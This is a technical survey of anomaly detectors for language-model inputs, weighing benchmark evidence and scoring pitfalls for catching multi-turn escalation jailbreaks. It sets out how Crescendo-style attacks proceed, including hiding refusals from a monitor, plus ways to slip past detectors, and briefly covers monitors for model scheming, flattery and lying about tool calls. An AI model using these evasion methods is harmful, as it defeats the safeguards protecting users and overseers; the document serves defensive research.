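# Geometric and structural anomaly detection for language-model inputs, and whether escalation can be flagged without labelled attacks

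## Attacks spread over a conversation, and how detectors are scored

An anomaly detector for language-model inputs compares a prompt or conversation with a record of what harmless users normally send, and flags it if it differs too much. Geometric detectors turn text into points and use the distances and paths between them. Structural detectors examine how the model processes the text. Their advantage is that they don't need earlier examples of the attack. Whether that holds for attacks that build up slowly over a conversation depends on what such attacks look like and how researchers score the detectors.

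A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Jailbreaks normally come from the user, but injections can come from someone else, because hostile text can reach a model through channels such as retrieved documents, e-mails and the output of software tools (Munirathinam, 2026, *Beyond Pattern Matching*).

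### Escalation

An escalation attack is a jailbreak spread over several turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Each message goes slightly further than the last, so no single message looks harmful. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced the standard example, Crescendo, and tested it on chat models available at the time.

The attacker opens with a general, harmless question related to the forbidden subject, such as one about its history. Each later message picks something out of the model's last answer and asks for a little more of it. The harmful material builds up in the model's replies, while the user's messages stay short and bland, often referring to the last reply as "it" or "that". If the model refuses, the attacker withdraws the question and rewords it. An automated version, in which a second language model writes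 the messages, allows up to ten such withdrawals. It also deletes the refused question from the target model's conversation history, so a monitor that inspects only that history cannot detect the refusal.

Russinovich and colleagues tested how much each message in one short attack contributed to its success. The attack had three messages and ended in a request for a paragraph of profanity. They measured the probability that LLaMA-2 70b would open its reply with a word of compliance. It was 99.9% with both preparatory messages in place and 17.3% without the first. When they kept the whole sequence but had the last message name the swear word instead of referring to it with a pronoun, the probability dropped below 1%. This is one sequence on one old model, so it shows little about models in general. Still, the blander last message was more likely to get compliance, which is a problem for any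 filter that reads messages one at a time.

These attacks are also short. In the automated tests, most tasks took fewer than five turns. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of the shape of such conversations, reports that successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. A detector of gradual drift may therefore have three or four data points to work with.

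On some models, gradual escalation succeeds more often than persistence alone. *SoK*, a review of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), compared three ways of pursuing the same aims. Against GPT-4o, a direct request succeeded 12% of the time, repeating it with minor rewording 18%, and an escalating conversation of similar length 71%. Three other models showed the same pattern. A second experiment fixed the number of turns and varied only the order of mild and strong questions. On Llama-3, a rising order succeeded in 82% of cases, against 46% for mild questions repeated and 48% for a shuffled order. On two Vicuna models, however, repeated mild questions did exactly as well as escalation.

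Escalating in even steps worked best on average across seven models. On Llama-3, however, a schedule that paused after the first step and saved its biggest jump for the end reached 96%, against 68% for even steps. A detector that looks for smooth drift might miss such a schedule. Li and colleagues conclude that often only a monitor that reads the whole session can recognise the intent behind an escalation attack, and that attackers can evade even that monitor by splitting a task over several sessions.

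### How much the conversation adds

The broadest recent comparison comes from the network-equipment company Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five developers with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
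| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 almost never fails in the first column but fails a quarter of the time in the second. The Amazon Nova model in the last row shows the reverse pattern, as do the two other Nova models in the study, so a conversation does not always help the attacker. Still, a buyer can learn little from a single-turn score about how well a model resists attacks spread over a conversation. Cisco had earlier found multi-turn success rates two to ten times the single-turn rates in eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

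Each model faced 2,006 single prompts and about 470 multi-turn attacks, so the columns do not compare the same requests. Cisco chose the prompts partly for their difficulty and tested the models without the filters used in real products, and it also sells protective software. Escalation does not account for most of the gap. Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families, including role-play and splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces, and a perfect detector of escalation would cover only the Crescendo family. That family had the lowest average success rate, 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, 29.89%.

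Closer comparisons of single-prompt and multi-turn attacks give mixed results. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark, compared single adversarial prompts with conversations that had the same harmful aims, and success rose with the number of turns. *APort Vault* (2026) tested an AI agent that handles payments. Extra turns raised the success of one technique, the forged receipt, from 1 in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183, but did almost nothing for any other. Success rates from different studies are not directly comparable. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found that the ranking of attacks changes substantially with the number of turns and retries allowed and with the judge used to decide what counts as success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not compare published rates, for much the same reasons.

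### Three ways to inspect an input

The simplest way to screen an input is to match it against handwritten rules for wordings that recur in attacks, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. Munirathinam, who wrote the open-source tool prompt-shield, ran its rules on three outside benchmarks. They caught about 92% of the injections that openly override the model's instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler indirect ones, which lack the telltale words. Escalation attacks contain even less wording that such rules can match.

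To train a classifier, developers collect attacks and harmless inputs, label them, and fit a model that gives each new text a score. The classifier copes better with paraphrase, but it may miss attacks that nobody has collected yet. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a sensible way to test this, which is to leave every example of one jailbreak type out of the training data and then count how many of that type the classifier catches.

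The remaining approach measures departure from ordinary use. A benign-only detector stores only harmless inputs, or a statistical summary of them, as a reference set and flags any input that lies far from it. This requires no information about attacks, but the detector cannot tell an attack from an unusual innocent question, and it misses attacks that look ordinary. Each message in a Crescendo attack is meant to look ordinary, so this approach can detect the attack only if the conversation as a whole looks unusual.

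The literature uses the word "anomaly" loosely. For example, *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) uses the term "semantic anomaly detection" for a classifier trained on a balanced set of benign and adversarial inputs. Because its training data included attacks, its results are not evidence about detectors trained without them.

### Embeddings and hidden states

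To measure a distance, a detector needs numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model, the encoder, assigns to a text, so that similar texts get nearby points. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose there were only two, and the encoder placed three questions like this:

- "How long should bread dough rise?" at (0.9, 0.1)
- "What oven temperature suits a sourdough loaf?" at (0.8, 0.2)
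- "Which locks open without a key?" at (0.1, 0.9)

The straight-line distance between the first two is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Between the first and the third it is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13. If the reference set contained only baking questions, the question about locks would stand out. It would stand out just as much if a locked-out tenant had sent it.

A hidden state, or activation, is also a list of numbers, but it comes from inside the target model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces one such list for every word or word fragment. The target model processes each message in the context of the earlier conversation, so its hidden states for "Tell me more about the second one" differ depending on whether the conversation is about bread or poisons. An encoder that receives only that message produces the same embedding in both cases. An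 operator can recover some of the context by feeding the encoder the whole conversation, but the newest message is then only a small part of what it encodes.

Lists of either kind can form a trajectory, which is an ordered series of points. A trajectory can have one point for each turn of a conversation, or one for each layer of the model as it processes a single prompt.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of internal signals for detecting prompt injection, notes that a company running an open-weight model on its own machines can read the model's hidden states. A monitor that reaches a model only through a provider's interface has no access to them.

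### Scoring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which an input counts as flagged. Two rates then describe the result:

- detection rate = flagged attacks ÷ all attacks
- false-positive rate = flagged benign inputs ÷ all benign inputs

Neither means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. The ten inputs below, with invented scores, show how changing the threshold improves one and worsens the other.

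| Input | Kind | Score | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak copied from a forum | attack | 0.95 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Harmful request in scrambled letters | attack | 0.88 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Novelist wanting a villain's threat | benign | 0.81 | | flagged | flagged |
| Order hidden in a web page | attack | 0.74 | | flagged | flagged |
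| Late message of an escalation attack | attack | 0.62 | | flagged | flagged |
| Nurse asking about overdoses | benign | 0.55 | | | flagged |
| Pasted error log | benign | 0.43 | | | flagged |
| Early message of an escalation attack | attack | 0.37 | | | flagged |
| Homework question | benign | 0.20 | | | |
| Bread recipe | benign | 0.08 | | | |
| **Detection rate** | | | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| **False-positive rate** | | | 0% | 20% | 60% |

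The strict threshold flags no harmless inputs but misses three out of five attacks. The loose one catches every attack, including the early escalation message, but also flags the novelist, the nurse and the error log. No threshold separates attacks from harmless inputs, because their scores overlap.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes that overlap in one number. The curve plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold loosens. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With five attacks and five benign inputs, there are 25 pairs, and the attack scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold, but it can make a detector look better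 than it would be in practice because it includes thresholds that no operator would use.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection is a harsher measure than AUROC. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the detector catches at least 95% of the attacks, then measures the share of benign inputs it flags. In the example, catching 95% of five attacks means catching all five, so the threshold has to drop to 0.37 and the false-positive rate is 60%, even though the AUROC is 0.80. A few hard-to-detect attacks determine this rate, and slow escalation is a likely source of them. Finding the threshold also requires labelled attacks, even when the detector was trained without any.

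Real systems show the same trade-off. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of incoming text under four differently worded sets of instructions. With one wording, the model caught 11% of indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 1.4%, while with another it caught 93% at a rate of 18.9% and flagged 91.1% of one collection of harmless e-mails. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 detection systems on a common benchmark. The commercial filter Lakera Guard had the highest jailbreak detection rate, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts, most of which were harmless requests formatted like attacks. On prompt-injection data, its false-positive rate was 14.4%, while PIGuard detected 92.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the benign inputs as much as on the detector. *BELLS-O*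 tested no multi-turn attacks, so its results don't show how well these systems detect escalation.

A detector's score can also depend on whether a study counts all attempted attacks or only those that worked. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, only 800 of 2,000 injections got Qwen, one of the two target models, to comply, and the study computes AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks. For conversations, the score can also depend on whether errors are counted per turn or per conversation. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of turns will, if its errors are independent, raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. Where attacks are rare, most of its alarms may be false.

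## Distance from ordinary prompts

A detector trained only on benign prompts needs a definition of "far from ordinary". Some detectors measure how improbable a prompt's wording is, and others measure where its embedding or hidden state falls among stored ones. An attack can be far from ordinary by one measure but not by another.

### Improbable wording

A language model gives each token, which is a word or part of one, a probability based on the text before it. Perplexity combines the probabilities p₁, …, p_T of a text's T tokens:

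perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) ÷ T)

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random strings have much higher perplexity than fluent English, so a filter can reject any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Perplexity filters were well suited to detecting greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a prominent attack of 2023. The attacker adds a suffix to a harmful request, and an optimiser keeps swapping the suffix's tokens until the model stops refusing. The basic search doesn't reward readable text, so the suffix is usually gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two filters on 20-token suffixes. One measured perplexity over the whole prompt and the other over short windows within it. Windows help because averaging over the whole prompt can hide a strange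 suffix behind a normal request. For instance, 100 tokens with a probability of 1 in 20, followed by 20 tokens at 1 in 20,000, have a combined perplexity of only about 63.

Both filters caught every optimised suffix. They also passed every prompt in AdvBench, but this does not show a false-positive rate of zero, because AdvBench is a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The filters detect gibberish, so they miss harmful requests that contain none.

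Jain and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the filter and sets the optimiser to favour low perplexity. When this preference was as strong as it could be without breaking the attack, almost all attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. This suggests that the optimiser had real trouble writing fluent text, which people and language models can do easily. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack with unreadable text and poorly against a readable one. Crescendo's short, natural questions give such a filter almost nothing to detect.

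### Distance from the average prompt

Embeddings and hidden states let a detector compare content as well as wording. The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the mean of the benign points, but it treats all directions alike, and ordinary prompts vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new point, μ is the mean of the benign points, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives differences less weight in directions where benign points vary a lot and more weight where they vary little.

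Suppose a benign cloud has its mean at (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The point (3, 0) is three units from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is only √(3² ÷ 4) = 1.5 because it lies along the wide direction. The point (0, 2) is two units away, but it lies along the narrow direction, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(2² ÷ 0.25) = 4. A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag only the second point.

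Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation between features. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second point is farther because benign points that are high on one coordinate are nearly always high on the other. A detector can therefore flag an unusual combination of features even when each feature is normal on its own.

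If the benign points follow a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve), ranking points by Mahalanobis distance d also ranks them by improbability, because the negative logarithm of a point's probability density equals ½d² plus a constant. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) used this relationship to find linguistic anomalies inside a language model.

Estimating Σ is harder for real embeddings than in the two-dimensional example. For embeddings with 1,024 coordinates, Σ has 524,800 distinct entries, and inverting it magnifies errors in the directions with little variance. One remedy is to keep only the directions in which the benign data vary most. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested both this variant and the full distance on hidden states from each layer.

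### Neighbours, boundaries and reconstruction

Real prompts form more than one cluster. Recipes, tax questions and pasted code may sit apart from each other, and the mean can fall in a gap where there are no prompts. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids using the mean by scoring a new prompt on its distance to the k-th closest stored prompt. With k = 1, a single odd prompt in the reference set is enough to make similar ones look normal, so larger values of k are safer. The local outlier factor refines this method by comparing how isolated a prompt is with how isolated its neighbours are, which helps when some clusters are denser than others.

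A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the benign points and flags any point outside it. Its parameter ν limits the share of training points that the boundary may leave out, so ν = 0.05 allows at most 5%. The boundary can bend around several clusters.

A related method fits a small sphere around most of the benign points. Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, did this for prompts to models that combine text and images. They worked in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits hierarchies, fixed the sphere's centre and fitted only its radius to harmless prompts. But the encoder had already been trained on pairs of safe and unsafe examples, and much of the detector's success may come from that training.

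Reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. It is measured with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. An autoencoder trained only on benign inputs should reconstruct similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a larger error marks a more anomalous input. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes JailDAM, a 2025 detector for models that accept images and text, as using this method.

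*NLP-ADBench* compared 19 anomaly detectors on eight text datasets and found that none was best overall. The choice of encoder also matters. *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* (2026) found that distance-based detectors work better with encoders trained to place similar texts together than with other pretrained encoders, and that a simple adjustment to the resulting embeddings can significantly improve detection.

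### Why the most probable point is not typical

In high dimensions, a prompt closer to the centre of the benign data is not always more ordinary. The reason is easier to see with a biased coin.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 0.003%. Any one sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13%. Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would therefore have good reason to suspect a different coin.

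Information theorists define the typical set as the sequences whose average surprise is close to the source's long-run average. For a sequence of n tosses with probability p, the average surprise is −(1/n) log₂ p. This coin's long-run average, its entropy, is 0.469 bits per toss. The all-heads sequence averages only 0.152 bits per toss, so it is not typical, even though it is the most probable sequence.

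Random points in a space with many dimensions mostly lie at about the same distance from the centre. Suppose each of D independent coordinates follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from the centre is then a sum of D squares that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √D. With 1,024 coordinates, that is 32, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the points form a thin shell. Practically no points land near the centre, even though the density is highest there, because that region is so small compared with the space further out. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in the embeddings of 10,000 harmless instructions.

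A typicality test can therefore flag a point for being too central as well as too remote. Likewise, a prompt that repeats one predictable word a thousand times can have very low perplexity, though few ordinary users would send it. But distance from the centre isn't enough to identify every unusual prompt, because the shell is vast and real prompts occupy only patches of it. An attack could lie at a distance of exactly 32 in a direction with no harmless prompts. To catch it, a detector has to measure how close it is to other prompts.

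### A detector built on neighbourhoods

Ganguly and colleagues started with about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Each of three encoders turns a prompt into an embedding, which the detector scales to length 1 so that only its direction matters.

For each encoder, the detector computes four features of a new prompt. Two use balls around the reference prompts. Each ball extends to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, so the balls are smaller where ordinary prompts are closer together. The other two use a ball around the new prompt, which extends to its k-th nearest neighbour in the test batch, the set of new prompts being examined together.

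- **Precision** is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of reference balls that contain it, divided by k times the size of the reference set.
- **Recall** is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball. (It has nothing to do with recall in the sense of detection rate.)
- **Coverage** is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt at all, and 0 otherwise.

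Four features from each of three encoders give 12 numbers. A density model, fitted only to the safe collection, learns which combinations of these numbers are usual, and the anomaly score rises as a new combination departs from them. For the density model, Ganguly and colleagues tried a one-class support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds.

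The best-known results, measured at 95% detection, are false-positive rates of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of offensive social-media posts. Ganguly and colleagues compare these with 75.2% and 61.7% for "the best baseline", which is DuoGuard, a trained classifier. But Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, had lower rates on the same data, at 51.7% and 10.7%. Compared with Perspective API, the improvement on Davidson is about threefold rather than nearly eighteenfold.

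The table takes the better of the two versions for each test and the strongest competitor in the same comparison. Lower is better.

| Test set | Neighbourhood detector | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 15.8% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3) |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
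| MaliciousInstruct | 59.0% | 71.0% (fDBD) |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest | 81.4% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |
| OR-Bench | 22.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard 3) |

The detector leads on three of the six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, which include AdvBench and XSTest, and trails on the other three. Even where it leads, the rate can be 59%, which no operator could accept. All six sets contain only single prompts, so they don't test escalation.

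OR-Bench measures over-refusal, using harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The detector came second to Llama Guard on this benchmark, but Ganguly and colleagues had fitted the detector to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts before testing it on another 1,500. A deployed version wouldn't have that advantage. The result shows that the detector can learn from thousands of examples to accept borderline requests, but not how a detector fitted to general instructions would treat them.

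The published false-positive rates also appear to be mislabelled, and look like the share of attacks that the detector missed at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts. One test used 250 harmless prompts and 46 attacks, and its reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, the reported 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 harmless ones.

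On that reading, the 2.0% for OffensEval means a detection rate of 98.0% at a false-positive rate of 5%. That is still a strong result, though a 5% rate would produce many false alarms in a busy service. On the same reading, the detector caught 41.5% of harmful prompts in HarmBench and 18.6% in XSTest.

### Harm or genre

In the OffensEval and Davidson tests, the harmful texts are social-media posts and the harmless texts are instructions and questions for an assistant. The two sets also differ in length, spelling, slang and purpose, so a detector that only recognised tweets would do extremely well. The obvious control is a set of harmless tweets. Without one, we can't tell from the 2.0% how much of the separation comes from harm.

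Several other results suggest that genre matters a great deal. In one test, Ganguly and colleagues used pairs of replies from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which human raters had chosen one reply and rejected the other. The chosen and rejected replies share a source and a style, and every method did about as well as chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because many of the chosen replies also contain profanity. That is a fair point, although their appendix lists the same dataset among the sources of the "safe" reference prompts. In another test, which contained nothing harmful, the reference set was mathematics problems and the outliers concerned subjects such as philosophy or cooking. Nearly all the detectors did extremely well.

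For WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and adversarial prompts, the evaluation counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or had an adversarial style. A harmless request written as a jailbreak therefore counted as an attack, and flagging it was scored as correct, even though a user would call it a false alarm.

The best evidence on the other side comes from HILL, a method that rewrites harmful demands as a student's questions. Early Crescendo messages often look like a student's questions too, so the result is relevant to escalation. The detector separated HILL attacks from harmless Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. But there were only 46 attacks, all from one rewriting method, so they may share a recognisable style. Ordinary students' questions about chemistry and medicine would have made a better comparison than Dolly's general instructions.

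### What the score of one prompt depends on

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test batch. For example, suppose the reference prompts are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, k is 1, and an attack is far away at 10.

If a similar attack at 10.5 is in the same batch, the first attack's ball has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference prompts. Recall and coverage are both 0, so the attack stands out. If the attack is instead in a batch with four ordinary prompts, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, its nearest neighbour is the one at 3.5, so its ball has a radius of 6.5 and contains the reference prompt at 4. Recall is then 1/5 and coverage is 1. An ordinary prompt at 2 alongside the same four prompts would get the same values.

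This does not depend on the chosen numbers. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a harmless prompt in a batch of n harmless prompts has an expected recall of k/n. If the other prompts in the batch come from the same population as the reference set, the same expected recall applies to any point. A ball that extends to the k-th nearest of the n − 1 others encloses, on average, k/n of that population, whether the prompt at its centre is harmless or an attack. When a batch contains one attack among ordinary prompts, recall therefore carries no information about the attack, and neither does coverage, which only records whether recall is above zero.

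In benchmarks, by contrast, hundreds or thousands of harmful texts of one kind arrive together. Each has close neighbours among the others, so their balls are small. The two batch features, recall and coverage, also contribute most to detection. In a test on several harm benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues found rates of roughly 20% to 35% with precision and density alone, under 4% with recall and coverage alone, and under 2% with all four. For a single attacker on a normal day, the rate is more likely to be near 20% to 35%, and perhaps worse, since the density model would still rely on informative values for recall and coverage.

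Expected recall also depends on batch size. With k = 5, it is 0.0005 for a harmless prompt in a batch of 10,000 and about 0.16 in a batch of 32, so an operator would have to fit the density model to batches of the size used in deployment. Ganguly and colleagues ran the detector on batches of 32 inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, but measured only its effect on speed. It slowed generation by at most 6%.

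The good results also depend on the encoders. With a larger, eight-billion-parameter encoder, the better version's rate rose from 2.0% to 28.4% on OffensEval and from 3.5% to 13.0% on Davidson.

### Mahalanobis distance on harmful text

The simpler distances did worse on the same data. In Ganguly and colleagues' full comparison, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.73 on toxic posts and comments, and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct. An AUROC of 0.22 means that harmful prompts were usually closer to the centre of the benign data than harmless ones, probably because "write instructions for …" is a very ordinary opening for an instruction, whatever follows it. Mahalanobis distance did better in an illustration using embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, where its AUROC was 0.944, against 0.733 for straight-line distance.

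An operator could in principle reverse the score and flag the most central prompts. But the operator would need labelled attacks to know that the score should be reversed, and a different attack might require the original score.

Hidden states may work better than embeddings. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests Mahalanobis distance on hidden states. Its benchmark, MOOD, appears to be a renamed version of MAAD. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall on MAAD.

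Existing safety classifiers have learned from so much data that nobody can be sure a given attack is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, and kept seven kinds of failure out of its training data. Most of the seven are bad behaviour by the model, such as extreme flattery or lying about a failed software call, and one is jailbreaks. The monitor adds a weighted Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score. These are the detection rates at a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar, harmless conversations:

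| Failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

The gain on jailbreaks is substantial. Feng and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance raises the overall average from 38.8% to 44.8%, but those averages include one set of familiar unsafe conversations. Across the seven unfamiliar failures alone, the average rises from 31.3% to 38.1%. The gain also depends on how many false alarms an operator will tolerate, and in the published averages it is only 1.2 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 0.5% but 12.2 points at 2%. These false-positive rates apply to familiar kinds of conversation, and unfamiliar harmless ones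 can set off far more alarms.

Feng and colleagues examined the guard model's hidden states to see why some failures are nearly undetectable. Familiar conversations mostly lie along a single line from safe to unsafe. Training a model to make one distinction can erase others from its hidden states, so a conversation that is new in some other respect may still fall on the line and look normal. Mahalanobis distance improved most on the guard model's own detection rate for failures far from the line.

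The experiment doesn't show how well Mahalanobis distance works without labelled examples of harm. Feng and colleagues fitted the distance only to safe conversations, but they report results only for the distance combined with the guard model, which was trained on labelled unsafe ones. They also used familiar unsafe conversations to set the distance's weight in the combined score. When they took the hidden states from the original pretrained model, which had not been trained on safety labels, the average across the seven failures was at most 32.7%, barely above the 31.3% for the guard model alone.

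## Structure in how a model processes one prompt

Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance measure how far a prompt lies from ordinary ones. Structure describes other properties of the same points, namely which are neighbours, how many dimensions they fill together, and whether they form clusters or leave holes. If every distance between the points doubled, a distance-based detector would need a new threshold, but each point would have the same neighbours and any holes would remain.

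A language model has plenty of structure to measure, because each layer produces a new hidden state for the prompt, and the prompt's neighbours may differ from layer to layer.

### Neighbours, layer by layer

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a detector based on these changes of neighbour. A jailbreak often combines a harmful request with extra material that gets the model to answer it. They hypothesise that the harmful request dominates at some layers, placing the prompt among harmful ones, while at others the extra material moves it towards harmless ones. An ordinary prompt should stay among harmless prompts at every layer.

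The detector's reference set contains 800 benign prompts and 800 harmful ones. The harmful prompts are plain requests, not jailbreaks. For each prompt, the detector stores the last token's hidden state at every layer. These states are a convenient summary of the prompt because the model computes them with access to all the earlier tokens.

When a new prompt arrives, the detector goes through the same steps at each layer:

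1. It takes the hidden state of the new prompt's last token.
2. It sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from that hidden state, nearest first.
3. It records the position of the first benign prompt in that order.

A rank of 1 means that the nearest reference prompt is benign. A rank of 6 means that five harmful prompts are nearer than any benign one. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so the prompt ends up with a list of 32 ranks, which is its trajectory through the layers. These invented lists are for a model with only five layers:

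| Prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to get candle wax out of a tablecloth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| How to make a bomb-shaped cake | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jailbreak | 2 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 1 |

The cake question contains an alarming word, so it starts near some harmful requests, but it soon settles among harmless ones. The jailbreak moves well into the harmful group at layer 3 but looks ordinary by layer 5. A detector that used only layer 5 couldn't tell the three apart. Real jailbreaks made with AutoDAN, a method that generates readable attacks, followed a similar path. They were closest to harmful requests at around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards harmless ones after about layer 22.

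The working version averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts, so one odd reference prompt can't change the result much. The lowest possible value is 5.5, the mean of the numbers from 1 to 10.

This method needs examples of harmful requests in its reference set, whether or not one counts them as labelled attacks. If the set held only benign prompts, a benign prompt would always come first and every list would be identical. Using ranks also discards the distances themselves. A prompt could be extremely far from all 1,600 references and still get a 1 at every layer, as long as the nearest reference was benign.

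### From ranks to an alarm

Zhang and colleagues fit an isolation forest to the lists of benign prompts only, then use it to decide which lists are unusual. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced this method in 2008. The idea is that random cuts separate an unusual item from the rest more quickly than a typical one.

To build one tree of the forest, the algorithm takes a random sample of benign lists, picks a layer at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random point between the lowest and highest rank at that layer. It splits each resulting group the same way until every list is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Suppose six benign lists have ranks of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 at layer 3. A random cut at that layer has a 75% chance of falling between 3 and 9, which isolates the last list immediately. Isolating one of the 2s takes several cuts, some at other layers.

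A new prompt follows the same cuts. The jailbreak in the table, with a rank of 12 at layer 3, always lands on the same side of the cut as the 9, so it tends to reach the end of the tree early. A rank of 400 would land on that side too. The forest can detect that a list is outside the benign range, but it is poor at measuring how far outside.

The anomaly score averages over many trees:

score = 2^(−h ÷ c)

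Here h is the average number of cuts the list passes through, and c is the number expected for a sample the size of the one in each tree. Zhang and colleagues used 500 trees with 512 lists each, which makes c about 11.6. A list that passes through an average of 11.6 cuts scores 0.5, and one that passes through an average of five scores 0.74.

The threshold is the (1 − β) quantile of the benign prompts' scores, where β is the target false-positive rate, so a share β of benign prompts score above it. With 200 benign prompts and a target of 5%, the threshold is just below the ten highest scores.

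Once the operator has built the forest, a prompt's score depends only on that prompt and the stored references. The detector can therefore score a single prompt, whereas the batch features in Ganguly and colleagues' neighbourhood detector were not useful for scoring one prompt at a time.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

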